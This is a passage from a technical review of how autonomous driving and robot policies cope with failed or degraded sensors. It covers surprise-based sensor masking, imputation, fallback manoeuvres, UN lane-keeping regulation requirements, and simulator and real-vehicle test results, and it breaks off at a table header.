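Suppose the model predicts that the car ahead is 30 m away, with a standard deviation of 1 m. If a camera image moves the estimate to 29.5 m, the surprise is 0.125. If a lidar scan instead moves the estimate to 20 m, the surprise is 50, and the lidar looks faulty.

At every step, the method searches for a set of sensors with low surprise:

1. Compute the surprise for each sensor alone, with the others zero-filled.
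2. Sort the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Starting from the complete set, mask the most surprising sensor, then the next one as well, and so on, computing the surprise each time.
4. Choose the action from whichever of these inputs gave the lowest surprise.

With seven sensors, this search takes at most 14 evaluations, compared with 127 for testing every possible combination, and the researchers found that it performed about as well. It depends on sensor dropout during training, because otherwise the zeros would themselves be unexpected inputs.

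The researchers tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, on stopping at a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. The policy had seven inputs, up to five of which were corrupted by noise, glare, jitter or delay. As more inputs failed, the ordinary policy's score often fell to zero or below, while the policy with surprise-based selection scored highest and its scores dropped only mildly. It also did better than a policy trained with random masking but unable to choose which inputs to mask. In Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, the surprise-based policy again scored highest when some of its three camera views were corrupted.

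Both tests were fairly forgiving because at least one input always stayed intact. The three views in Safety Gymnasium overlap. In CARLA, four of the inputs are top-down maps drawn by the simulator, and one of these contains everything the simulator can show. If that map is the intact input, the policy has lost very little, but no real sensor produces such a map.

A more basic weakness of surprise is that real events can be surprising too. Suppose a truck cuts in at 20 m just after the camera has frozen. The lidar detects the truck, which causes a large surprise, while the frozen camera still shows the car at 30 m, as predicted. A system that minimises surprise could reject the lidar and keep the camera. In the CARLA tests, all policies performed worse when images arrived late or were repeated, although the policy with selection still did best.

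A detector trained on examples of faults can do badly on faults it hasn't seen. On the four-lane road, with a single input and 75% of frames corrupted, the researchers compared surprise with a classifier trained to recognise random pixel noise. With the classifier, the average score was 572 under that noise, but −466 under jitter and −578 under glare. With surprise, the scores were 242, 72 and 100. Scores varied widely between runs, but the pattern is what one would expect from a classifier trained on only one kind of fault.

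### Holding the last value or predicting the next one

Once the software has rejected a sensor, it can leave the input out, if the policy was trained to work without it, or fill in an estimated value, which is called imputation. The simplest method is to hold the last good value. Prediction updates that value over time, using the machine's own motion and whatever else is known. The table compares holding and prediction for a car at 30 m/s that loses its measurement of the distance ahead.

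| Situation | Method | Error after 0.5 s | Error after 2 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stationary queue ahead | Hold the last distance | 15 m | 60 m |
| Stationary queue ahead | Predict from both vehicles' last speeds | 0 m | 0 m |
| Car ahead at the same speed starts braking at 6 m/s² | Hold the last distance | 0.75 m | 12 m |
| Car ahead at the same speed starts braking at 6 m/s² | Predict from both vehicles' last speeds | 0.75 m | 12 m |

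Prediction removes the error caused by the car's own motion, but if something unforeseen happens after the sensor is lost, prediction is no better than holding the last value.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* also tests prediction on policies with a single input. The system rejects an image if its reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal, and then acts on the world model's predicted state. The prediction gradually drifts from the true state, so when the system accepts an image again, it resets its internal state to match that image. Corrupting a larger share of the images did more harm than corrupting each one more strongly. That makes sense if drift is the main problem, because stronger corruption makes no difference once an image is rejected, while a longer run of rejected images gives the drift more time to grow.

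### Retrieving the missing input from demonstrations

Another option is to look for a similar situation in recorded data and copy the missing sensor's reading from it. Ismkhan and Bouchahcia (2026) do this with RL4IL, a method they present in *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning*. They tested it on three suites from LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks with a scene camera, a wrist camera and a written instruction. Each suite has ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task.

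An existing image-and-text network, which RL4IL does not retrain, converts each camera's images and the instruction into 512 numbers each. If the wrist camera is missing at the start of a trial, the method works as follows:

1. Find the demonstrations closest to the current situation, judging only by the scene camera and the instruction.
2. Enlarge this pool with the nearest neighbours of those demonstrations, then their neighbours, up to six links away.
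3. Rank the pool with a small network. In training, reinforcement learning rewarded this network for preferring demonstrations whose wrist-camera numbers were close to the true ones.
4. Blend the wrist-camera numbers of the 32 highest-ranked demonstrations into one estimate, using attention weights.
5. Search the library again with all three inputs, now including the estimate, and select the best-matching demonstration with a second ranking network and its own attention layer.
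6. Replay the recorded actions of that demonstration.

The table shows the share of successful trials, alongside the best of five other imitation-learning methods in each condition.

| Task suite | Missing camera | RL4IL | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Scene | 70.0% | 8.4% |
| Goal | Wrist | 70.5% | 20.0% |
| Object | Scene | 73.3% | 29.5% |
| Object | Wrist | 67.7% | 22.6% |
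| Spatial | Scene | 54.0% | 14.4% |
| Spatial | Wrist | 44.1% | 11.2% |

These differences are large, even with standard deviations of around 20 percentage points for RL4IL. It is unclear how much of the success comes from imputation, because Ismkhan and Bouchahcia do not compare RL4IL with a version that simply leaves out the missing camera, and the instruction alone may provide much of the information needed to identify a suitable demonstration. They also give no results with both cameras working, so the effect of losing one is unknown. One of the competing methods was trained with camera dropout but never exceeded 4%. That is low compared with what sensor dropout has achieved on other robots, so the baseline may have been weak.

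The last step limits where RL4IL can be used, because the robot observes the scene once and then replays the actions without checking the result. A camera failure during the replay therefore has no effect, but the robot also cannot react if the object slips or somebody moves it. The method also needs a separate detector to identify which camera is missing.

### How imputation errors can feed on themselves

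When a system imputes at every step, acting on its estimates can take the machine into states where the imputer is less accurate. RL4IL avoids this problem by imputing only once.

Suppose a car has lost its lane camera, and a network estimates the offset from the lane centre using the other sensors. As in the earlier examples, the steering removes half of the estimated offset at every step. The offset never exceeded 0.3 m in the training drives, and the network learned never to output more than that. Suppose a crosswind then pushes the car 0.2 m sideways at every step. With a working camera, the car would settle 0.4 m from the centre, where half the offset equals the push. With the network's estimate, the correction never exceeds 0.15 m, so once the car is more than 0.3 m out, it moves another 5 cm at every step until it leaves the lane.

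An open-loop test on the recorded drives would again miss this problem. Engineers can reduce it by letting the policy drive on imputed values in a simulator, recording the true values alongside them, and training the imputer on the resulting data. Having the imputer output a variance with each estimate also helps, because the car can then slow down as the estimates become less certain.

### Slowing down

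The speed at which a car can safely continue depends on how far its remaining sensors reach. If they reliably detect obstacles up to a distance R, the car takes t seconds to react and it brakes at a rate a, its speed v has to satisfy

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ R

Suppose a car has lost its lidar and its cameras reach only 40 m. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 64 km/h. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², it is about 51 km/h. If fog caused the lidar loss, the cameras' range will have shrunk too, and the car has to calculate its safe speed from the shorter range.

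This is one reason to have a separate fault detector even when the fusion network has gates. A gate can reduce a bad sensor's influence on the detected objects, but it does not by itself slow the car down.

The software also needs a rule for when to start using a recovered sensor again. A camera with a loose cable may return and fail several times a minute, and switching over each time would make the control jerky. The software could wait until the camera has agreed with the other sensors for a couple of seconds before using it again.

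### Stopping is also a control problem

Cutting the power is often an unsafe way to stop. A drone that switches off its motors at a height of 10 m hits the ground 1.4 seconds later at about 50 km/h. A two-legged robot collapses, and an arm may drop whatever it is holding. A car can brake, but it may be hit from behind if it stops in a fast lane. A *fallback manoeuvre* therefore needs its own controller, which in turn needs sensors.

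| Fallback | Measurements it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| Car brakes in its lane | Position in the lane, own speed |
| Car pulls over to the hard shoulder | The same, plus traffic beside and behind |
| Drone lands | Tilt, height, rate of descent |
| Two-legged robot lowers itself to the ground | Tilt, joint angles, foot contact |
| Arm holds its position without dropping the object | Joint angles, grip force |

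The right fallback depends on which sensor has failed, so engineers have to choose one for every entry in the loss specification. For example, a car that has lost its rear-facing sensors should not pull across a busy lane, so braking in its own lane may be safer.

The fallback also has to start early enough to succeed. In the earlier calculation, a balancing robot could go without its sensor for about a third of a second. If detecting the loss takes 0.3 s, the robot has almost no time left to lower itself. It needs either a second tilt sensor or a policy that keeps it balanced without relying on detection.

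### What the lane-keeping regulation requires

Regulation No. 157 requires the system to check itself continuously for failures and for a reduced detection range. After the car starts, for example, the system may confirm its range by detecting at least one object at or beyond the distance the manufacturer declared. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations, and the amended 2023 version allows speeds of up to 130 km/h.

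The regulation lists the failure of a single sensor as an example of a system failure. What has to happen next depends on whether the system can still meet all the requirements. If it can, because other sensors cover the same area, the car may carry on. If it cannot, the sequence is:

1. The system immediately asks the driver to take over.
2. It keeps driving in the meantime. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it.
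3. After four seconds at the latest, it makes the warning more insistent, for example by vibration.
4. If the driver still has not responded, it begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, but no earlier than ten seconds after the first request.
5. It brings the car to a standstill with the hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can use the system again only after restarting the engine.

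The ten-second wait greatly increases how long the policy must be able to drive without the failed sensor. If the car holds 30 m/s until it brakes, it covers 15 m during a detection delay of 0.5 s, 300 m while waiting for the driver and 112.5 m while braking to a stop at 4 m/s², a total of about 430 m in 18 seconds. Slowing down during the wait shortens this distance, but a policy that can drive for only a second or two after a loss would not be enough.

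In a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin at once, with harder braking. A single sensor failure counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. A manufacturer whose system relies on an immediate stop after losing a sensor would therefore have to show that the loss counts as severe.

The car has to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, such as on the hard shoulder. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, unless a failure prevents them from doing so safely. The regulation also covers cases where the system misperceives something even though nothing has failed. A single such error should not lead to a hazardous event, and the manufacturer has to describe how the design achieves this and demonstrate that it is safe.

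The new UN rules for fully autonomous driving include draft Regulation No. 185, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). UN News reports that manufacturers will have to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, which could reveal sensor failures missing from a loss specification. In a proposal for the accompanying guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the fallback is expected to end with the car stopped and the parking brake on. The car could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and on what the system can still do.

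China's own mandatory standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it also requires a minimum risk manoeuvre if the person responsible for taking over does not respond, and the system must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre.

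## Test results from driving

A car under the lane-keeping regulation may have to keep driving for ten seconds or more after losing a sensor. Detection scores are of little use in predicting how well it would drive during that time. Closed-loop tests measure the driving itself, and most of them run in the CARLA simulator.

### A fault simulator and a design that learns from it

The August 2026 study *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* reports separate results for camera, lidar and joint faults. Its fusion design, VG-SAF, estimates the reliability of each part of the camera image and lidar scan, and reduces the influence of the less reliable parts. If mud on a lens hides a fifth of the image, for example, a system that discards the whole camera also loses the other four fifths.

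The researchers wrote a fault simulator for training and testing. Its eight camera faults are a blackout or whiteout, patches of noise, glare spots, mud, darkness, motion blur, ghost images and a colour shift. The five lidar faults are jamming of the whole scan, losses that depend on distance (as in fog), a blocked sector, false returns from dust, and measurement noise. The simulator also produces a damage map for every damaged frame, giving each pixel or grid cell a value between 0 (untouched) and 1 (destroyed).

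One network processes the images and another the lidar scans, and each predicts a variance for every cell of its output. Training runs a clean and a damaged version of the same frame through the network and sets this target for the damaged one:

log(variance) = log(variance in the clean version) + α × damage

With α = 3, the target variance is e³ (about 20) times the clean variance for a destroyed pixel and about 4.5 times for a half-damaged one. VG-SAF can have such a target, which *MambaFusion* lacks, because the researchers created the damage and know where it is.

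Two factors then multiply each sensor's features. The first works cell by cell:

local gate = exp(−gain × variance)

If the gain were 0.1, a cell with a variance of 1 would keep 90% of its strength and a cell with a variance of 20 would keep 14%. The second factor is a single weight for the whole sensor, always between 0.15 and 0.85. It compares the two sensors by their 25th-percentile variance, so a camera with a few bad patches loses little influence. From the combined features, the network outputs four points for the car to drive through and an uncertainty for the whole path. The uncertainty could be used to slow the car down, but the driving tests do not include such a response.

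### Results for camera, lidar and joint faults

The researchers tested VG-SAF on Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes that average 1.5 km. For each route, they picked one camera fault and one lidar fault at random, and each lasted the whole route. *Route completion* is the share of the route that the car covers. The *infraction score* starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The *driving score* is route completion multiplied by the infraction score. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations for the driving score.

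| Faulty sensor | Design | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | Camera only | 18.4 ± 6.1 | 73.2% | 0.25 |
| Camera | Fusion with equal weights | 14.7 ± 5.8 | 68.5% | 0.22 |
| Camera | TransFuser | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 84.6% | 0.40 |
| Camera | VG-SAF | 42.6 ± 5.9 | 91.2% | 0.51 |
| Lidar | Lidar only | 16.8 ± 6.5 | 67.4% | 0.23 |
| Lidar | Fusion with equal weights | 16.2 ± 6.0 | 71.8% | 0.24 |
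| Lidar | TransFuser | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 88.7% | 0.44 |
| Lidar | VG-SAF | 44.9 ± 5.4 | 92.5% | 0.53 |
| Both | Fusion with equal weights | 10.8 ± 5.2 | 62.3% | 0.18 |
| Both | TransFuser | 24.5 ± 7.0 | 77.4% | 0.34 |
| Both | VG-SAF | 38.2 ± 6.1 | 86.8% | 0.47 |

TransFuser is an older design in which camera and lidar features exchange information through attention. With a faulty camera, it still covered 85% of the route on average but lost most of its score to infractions. In one replay with a darkened image, it treated the gravel beside a curve as road and left the carriageway, while VG-SAF stayed on it.

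VG-SAF leads TransFuser by 10.5, 8.5 and 13.7 points. With three runs per condition and this much variation between runs, no single lead is conclusive, though VG-SAF is ahead in all three cases. The comparison also favours VG-SAF because the researchers designed both the network and the faults, and trained VG-SAF on the same 13 fault types used in the test, though on other routes and sometimes at lower severity. They do not state whether the other designs were trained on these faults too.

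Each single-sensor policy was tested with faults in its own sensor, so the table also lacks a score for switching to the healthy sensor, which is probably the baseline an engineer would want most. It has no scores without faults either.

It is uncertain how much of VG-SAF's lead over TransFuser comes from the gates. In a separate test, the researchers damaged the inputs with random and oval masks that match none of the 13 faults. At 90% damage to the lidar input, the average weight of lidar features fell from 0.25 to 0.01. At the same level of camera damage, the weight of camera features fell only from 0.50 to 0.38, and it rose when both inputs were damaged. Yet the lead was larger for camera faults than for lidar faults, so training on damaged images may account for part of the lead.

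The same test measured how far the planned points were from the correct ones. With about half of both inputs damaged, the typical error was near 1.3 m with the gates switched off, 0.4 m with only the weight for the whole sensor, and 0.3 m with both factors. The result with the gates off probably exaggerates their benefit, because the later layers were trained on gated features, not full-strength ones.

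VG-SAF detects colour shifts poorly because they barely change its variance estimates. The researchers also warn that it cannot find reliable cells once a sensor's signal is lost completely. For that case they recommend a separate fault signal or a fallback policy.

### Hiding parts of both sensors

*MaskFuser* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same 36 routes but hid a random share of the camera and lidar features. Its network converts data from both sensors into tokens. Before learning to drive, it is trained to reconstruct the full inputs with 75% of the tokens hidden. The table gives driving scores.

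| Share of features hidden | NEAT (camera only) | TransFuser | MaskFuser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20.6 | 47.0 | 49.1 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 23.5 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 11.1 | 12.6 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 5.1 | 6.7 |

Masking 25% of the features halved TransFuser's score, even though it had extra training on masked inputs. Random masking affects both sensors at once, so neither is an intact backup for the other. MaskFuser's advantage was largest at 25% masking and small at higher rates, and at 50% it covered slightly less of the route than TransFuser. MaskFuser was trained on 200,000 additional frames, which may explain some of its lead. Duan and colleagues did not test the loss of a whole sensor.

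Measured against the fault-free row's score of 47.0, TransFuser in the VG-SAF study lost about a third of its score to camera faults, a little under a quarter to lidar faults and about half to joint faults. These shares are only approximate because each study trained its own version of TransFuser.

Another design, PolicyFuser, trains a separate policy for each sensor and reconciles their outputs, so it should handle sensor faults well. The VG-SAF paper describes both PolicyFuser and MaskFuser but tests neither, because a fair comparison would have required matching their training and test set-ups. It is therefore unclear which of the three designs copes best with a faulty sensor.

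### Obstacles that the lidar shows and the policy ignores

A second sensor is useful as a backup only if the policy has learned to act on it. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven driving models with intact sensors on CARLA routes that contained unfamiliar objects. One of them, TransFuser++, combines a camera with lidar, like its predecessor TransFuser. It often drove into large obstacles that were plainly visible in its lidar data. On routes with such obstacles, the harmonic mean of its driving score and success rate was 22.8 out of 100, compared with 80.8 on familiar routes.

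At construction sites, removing the main warning sign lowered the same measure from 33.2 to 0, although the site still blocked the lane. TransFuser++ had apparently learned to change lanes in response to the sign, or to its shape in the lidar data. All the models failed when a wall blocked the whole road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. The photograph should not affect the lidar readings, which measure the distance to the wall.

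If a policy like this one lost its camera, the lidar would still detect an obstacle ahead, but the car might not brake for it. Engineers can check for this before removing any sensor by placing unfamiliar objects in the lane and seeing whether the car stops.

### A safe stop can score worse than reckless driving

The driving score is a poor measure for a car that stops when it loses a sensor. If the camera fails 10% of the way along a route and the car pulls over safely, its driving score is 10 × 1 = 10. A car that drives on, covers 70% of the route and collects enough infractions for a multiplier of 0.25 scores 70 × 0.25 = 17.5. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes the same weakness in measures based on reaching a goal, where a correct stop in front of an impassable road scores the same as a failure.

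The controller that Duan and colleagues used makes a car that has stood still for a long time move forward at up to 4 m/s, to free it if it is stuck. This rule makes sense for a car with working sensors, but it would also push a car without a camera back into traffic. A test of sensor loss should switch the rule off and score a safe stop separately from a crash.

### Faults injected into a real car

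In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested 72 kinds of camera and lidar degradation on recorded data, then most of them on a moving Volkswagen Passat. They altered the sensor data on board as the car drove at 20 km/h along a public street with three curves and parked cars. One driving system steered from camera images alone, and the other detected obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them.

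Errors on recorded data poorly predicted which faults would make the car fail. Simulated raindrops produced a mean squared steering error of 0.80 on recorded images, but the car completed the route even at the highest severity. A filter that removes the coarse structure of the image produced an error of 0.10, but the car hit an obstacle after 96% of the route at the highest severity.

The lidar system's driving results also differed from what its performance on recorded data suggested. On recorded data, the system kept 74% of its original detections with random points removed and 75% with some of the laser beams removed. On the road, the car completed the route at every severity with random points missing, but collided at two of three severities with beams missing. Impulse noise left 96% of detections intact but still caused a failure at all three severities.

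Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that flickering detections caused some of these failures. In the successful drives, the system detected at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 m, averaged over each drive, but it sometimes lost a vehicle for a few frames. The average does not show these gaps, yet a planner steering around a parked car may swing back towards it during one.

The researchers ran 119 of these tests on the car, spread over dozens of faults and severities, so chance may explain some individual outcomes. Neither system fused cameras with lidar, so the tests measure how harmful a fault is when no other kind of sensor can compensate. Additional training on altered images made the camera system more robust to real rain, glare and sensor artefacts without making it worse in normal conditions.

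### Planning a path from blank images

A test with missing images illustrates a further problem with testing planners on recorded drives. *Bridging Past and Future* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents BridgeAD, a planner that uses six cameras and its own earlier predictions and plans. Given images from a nuScenes drive, it plans the next three seconds. The path error is the distance between the planned position and the human driver's actual position, averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead.

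| Images | Average path error | Planned paths that hit something |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All six cameras | 0.59 m | 0.09% |
| Front camera only | 0.68 m | 0.22% |
| All blank | 2.76 m | 1.83% |

Losing five of the six cameras added only 9 cm to the path error. The collision figure more than doubled, though from a very low level. The side and rear cameras still matter when the car changes lanes or somebody approaches from the side, but such moments are a small part of the recordings.

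BridgeAD's error with blank images is also smaller than it should be for a planner with no camera input. It was off by 2.76 m on average, compared with 2.11 m on the same measure for ST-P3, a 2022 planner with working cameras. BridgeAD still receives a command to turn left, turn right or go straight, and on a recorded drive a typical path for that command is often close to correct.

Planners that also receive the car's own speed can do much better without camera images. Suppose a planner assumes the car will hold its current speed, but the driver accelerates gently at 0.2 m/s². The error after t seconds is ½ × 0.2 × t², which is 0.1 m after one second, 0.4 m after two and 0.9 m after three, or 0.47 m on average. That is less than BridgeAD's error with all six cameras working, and it would be the same if every camera failed.

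Zhai and colleagues made this point in 2023 with AD-MLP, a small network that plans from the car's own motion without camera or lidar data. Its path errors on nuScenes rivalled those of camera-based planners. Zhang, Song and colleagues report that AD-MLP completed no routes successfully on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes that each contain one difficult situation. Its path error there was 3.64 m, against 0.71 m for BridgeAD. The weakness therefore lies partly in the nuScenes recordings, in which steady driving is common, and partly in the open-loop method.

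Even on Bench2Drive, a smaller path error did not reliably mean better driving. A version of the TCP planner had an error of 1.70 m and a driving score of 59.9, while BridgeAD, with its much smaller error, scored 50.1. TCP had an advantage in training, since it also learned from the internal features of an expert driver. BridgeAD's open-loop collision rate was 0.09%, but in a simulator that turns nuScenes scenes into dangerous situations, it collided in 76% of runs with all its cameras working, or 46% with an extra step that corrects the planned path.

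A small increase in path error after sensor loss is therefore weak evidence that a car could drive without the sensor. Before relying on such a result, engineers should repeat the test on the same recordings with all images blank. If the error hardly rises, the test does not measure whether the system uses its cameras.

### The 2021 study of detection and motion prediction

Four years after Liu and colleagues' simulated racing tests, Mohta, Chou and colleagues at Uber's self-driving unit applied sensor dropout to real driving data in *Investigating the Effect of Sensor Modalities in Multi-Sensor Detection-Prediction Models* (2021). Their network combines lidar, radar and a front camera to detect vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists and predict their movement over the next three seconds. During training, they dropped the camera and the radar with a probability of 0.2 each, and the *lidar intensity*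 (the brightness of each returned pulse) with a probability of 0.1.

The study is still useful because, for each input, the researchers also trained a separate network without it. The difference between that network and the full one shows how much the input's information helps. Any further loss when an ordinary network suddenly loses the input occurs because the network wasn't trained to work without it. The table gives average precision in percent.

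| Missing input | Detecting | Nothing missing | Ordinary training | Sensor dropout | Never had the input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radar | Vehicles | 85.8 | 81.2 | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| Camera | Cyclists | 72.9 | 68.9 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Lidar intensity | Cyclists | 72.9 | 63.7 | 72.2 | 71.6 |
| Lidar intensity | Pedestrians | 88.1 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 87.3 |

Radar did not measurably improve vehicle detection, but a network trained with radar and without sensor dropout lost 4.6 points when radar was removed. Sensor dropout recovered nearly all of that loss. Radar did help predict where vehicles would go, because it measures speed directly. The typical error after three seconds was 36.0 cm with radar and 37.3 cm for a network trained without radar. When radar was removed, the error rose to 41.3 cm for the network trained without dropout and 37.7 cm for the one trained with it.

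Sensor dropout did not similarly compensate for a missing camera. Within the camera's field of view, precision for cyclists fell from 79.1% to between 74.5% and 74.8% when the camera was removed, regardless of how the network had been trained. The camera evidently provides information about cyclists that the remaining sensors do not.

With all inputs present, the network trained with dropout performed about as well as the ordinary one. Dropping the camera more often in training improved results when the camera was missing but worsened them when it was present. Setting the camera's features to zero worked better than feeding a black image through the encoder. Mohta and colleagues could not remove the lidar completely, because the network uses the positions of lidar points to combine the other features. The study is open-loop, so it does not show how missing inputs would affect driving.

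### Which sensor matters most

Studies disagree about which sensor's loss harms detection most. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests deliberate attacks, some of which resemble natural faults. For CRN, a detector that combines cameras and radar, strong blur in the front camera lowered detection precision by 25%, whereas removing 70% of the radar points lowered it by 3%. In the 2021 study, however, losing radar harmed vehicle detection more than either of the other two losses.

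| Test | Task | Most harmful loss or fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mohta and colleagues, ordinary training | Detecting vehicles | Radar |
| Mohta and colleagues, ordinary training | Detecting cyclists | Lidar intensity |
| *MambaFusion* | Detecting objects in 3D | Lidar |
| Zhou and colleagues | Detecting objects with cameras and radar | Camera |
| TransFuser on Longest6 | Driving through simulated towns | Camera, by a small margin |

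The results disagree partly because the tasks differ. A 3D detection score depends on placing boxes accurately, which lidar does best, and traffic lights do not count towards it. On a city route, the colour of a light matters a great deal, and only the camera measures it. The systems also have different backup sensors. CRN has no lidar, so when its images are blurred, it has only sparse radar points for locating objects.

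Training can also change how sensors rank in importance. When Mohta and colleagues trained their network with sensor dropout, losing radar lowered its score on vehicles by only half a point, a difference that chance or a slightly different drop rate might produce. A ranking from a network with ordinary training therefore describes what that network relied on, and retraining may change the ranking.

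Few studies test different sensors with equally severe faults. TransFuser scored 32.1 with camera faults and 36.4 with lidar faults, but the two sets of faults differed in strength, and the gap between the scores is smaller than the variation between runs. Even when a sensor is lost completely, the effect depends on the driving situation. For example, a car may drive well without its camera on an empty motorway but have trouble at a traffic light.

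### Evidence from cars on the road

In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the warning came too late or not at all. None of the driving scores above would reflect this, because they include distance and infractions but not warnings. Closed-loop tests could easily measure the time from the start of a fault to the first warning, and how far the car travels in between.

A list of incidents also isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, which requires knowing how often sensors failed or degraded without a crash and how far the cars drove in those conditions. Operators could collect both figures by logging every sensor fault with its duration, the weather and what the car did next. They could also use these logs to check whether simulated faults resemble those on the road.

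## Test results from robot arms, legged robots and drones

Researchers can disable a sensor on a real robot without endangering traffic, and robots have joint and touch sensors that driving tests do not cover. The study by Peri and colleagues is still the broadest of these robot tests. It covers joint sensors and cameras, walking and manipulation, and a real two-legged robot. Later studies mostly test one kind of robot, but they add faults it left out, such as cameras that fail halfway through a task.

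### How the Robust Multimodal Encoder handles a missing sensor

Peri and colleagues put a network called the Robust Multimodal Encoder between the sensors and an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy. The encoder turns whatever inputs are present into a list of 512 numbers, which the policy uses instead of the raw readings.

The encoder treats images and body sensors differently, using a small image network to condense each image into one token. A transformer then combines the tokens, using an extra token that is always present to collect information from the others. If a camera fails, the software leaves out its token, as the car detector CMT does.

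The researchers also tried giving each body sensor its own token, but training became unstable. On a simulated walking figure, four of five training runs failed with 16 attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel), and every run failed with four or eight heads. A body sensor supplies only two to seven numbers, and they suspect that expanding these to 512 adds redundant values that slow learning. The final design combines all body readings and the mask into one vector, which a small network turns into one token.

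Training picks a random group of modalities and removes each one with a fixed probability. The group never includes every modality, so at least one always remains. Both the transformer and the dropout matter. On three simulated arm tasks, the transformer succeeded nearly twice as often on average as plain layers like those in Liu and colleagues' racing car, although both were trained with missing sensors.

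### Zero-filling, imputation and masked training

On the simulated walking figure, Peri and colleagues compared masked training with zero-filling and with a network that predicted the missing reading from the last ten states. With every sensor working, ordinary policies scored 900 to 950. The prediction network scored higher on average than zero-filling, and masked training scored higher still.

Imputation failed on a simulated version of Cassie, a two-legged robot. The predicted readings were accurate for the first five to ten steps but became much worse around steps 15 to 20, and the robot fell after about 250 steps. The researchers suspect that the imputation errors compounded. Giving the imputer 50 past states made no clear difference, and giving it a memory only slightly delayed the large errors.

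The camera experiments used five simulated arm tasks from the ManiSkill2 benchmark. The policy receives colour and depth images from two cameras, one on the robot and one outside it. The table gives average success rates with one of these four inputs missing, alongside results for an ordinary policy that has all four.

| Task | Ordinary policy, all inputs | Encoder without masked training | Masked training plus image reconstruction | Robust Multimodal Encoder |
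| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up a cube | 100% | 17% | 72% | 86% |
| Pick up a household object | 83% | 18% | 62% | 79% |
| Stack cubes | 96% | 15% | 72% | 82% |
| Open a drawer | 81% | 19% | 70% | 79% |
| Open a door | 76% | 28% | 65% | 77% |

Without masked training, the encoder can still leave out a missing image's token, but success then averages only 19%. Leaving out tokens was not enough for car detectors either. The version in the fourth column was trained to reconstruct missing images from the remaining inputs. This did not help, probably because those inputs do not fully determine the missing image.

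In a harder test, the Robust Multimodal Encoder received only one of the four image inputs, along with the body sensors. It kept about 70 to 80% of the performance it had with all sensors. It generally did better with an image from the outside camera than with one from the camera on the robot.

### Walking without four joint sensors

Peri and colleagues then tested the physical Cassie robot. They disabled sensors that measure the angle and speed of the shin and tarsus joints, two joints in each leg that no motor drives directly. The robot had to walk 2.43 m at 0.25 m/s, which should take 9.7 seconds, and turn once on the spot, which should take 24 seconds. Each entry is the average of two trials.

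| Failed sensors | Ordinary policy, walking | Masked policy, walking | Ordinary policy, turning | Masked policy, turning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.0 s | 10.1 s | 25.0 s | 25.1 s |
| Left tarsus | 12.0 s | 7.8 s | 30.0 s | 25.8 s |
| Right tarsus | 13.0 s | 8.1 s | 32.5 s | 26.9 s |
| Left shin | Fell | 9.3 s | Fell | 25.2 s |
| Right shin | Fell | 9.2 s | Fell | 25.4 s |
| Both shins | Fell | 8.7 s | Fell | 25.4 s |
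| All four | Fell | 7.7 s | Fell | 25.4 s |

The ordinary policy, which received zeros for the missing readings, fell whenever a shin sensor was out. The masked policy kept walking even with all four sensors out. In that case it walked about 27% faster than commanded, but the ordinary policy also walked 22% too fast with every sensor working, so the sensor losses may not be the cause.

Cassie could evidently walk without these sensors, so the ordinary policy fell because of how it had been trained. The researchers never removed sensors on the motor-driven joints or any that the low-level controller requires, so the experiment does not show what happens when a robot loses a sensor it needs. Because the mask flagged every loss, the experiment also did not test fault detection.

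Two trials per entry are too few to estimate how often the robot would fall. The masked policy completed 24 short runs with failed sensors, but a robot with a 1-in-20 chance of falling on each run would get through 24 runs without a fall 29% of the time.

Masking increased training time from 13 to 20 hours for picking up a cube and from 25 to 32 hours for stacking cubes. Training Cassie took about 70 hours with or without masking.

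### Cameras that fail during a task

Since 2024, researchers have applied masked training to *vision-language-action models*, large pretrained policies that act on images and a written instruction. Jiang and colleagues tested two of them, π0.5 and GR00T, on 18 kitchen tasks with 50 scenes each. With all cameras working, π0.5 solved 362 of the 900 scenes and GR00T solved 405. They then reran each solved scene and permanently removed cameras after 30, 45 or 60% of the time the policy had originally needed. In the two-armed robot test by Shikada and colleagues, each camera loss was brief, and Ismkhan and Bouchahcia removed a camera before the robot started moving.

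The paper's own method, MINT, trains a policy further with cameras missing from 40% of the examples, and can fill in predicted images while the robot runs. The table gives the share of previously solved scenes that the policy still solved after camera loss, averaged over the tasks. The base cameras are fixed to the robot's body and show the wider scene.

| Policy | Wrist camera lost at 30% | Wrist camera lost at 60% | Base cameras lost at 30% | Base cameras lost at 60% | All lost at 30% | All lost at 60% |
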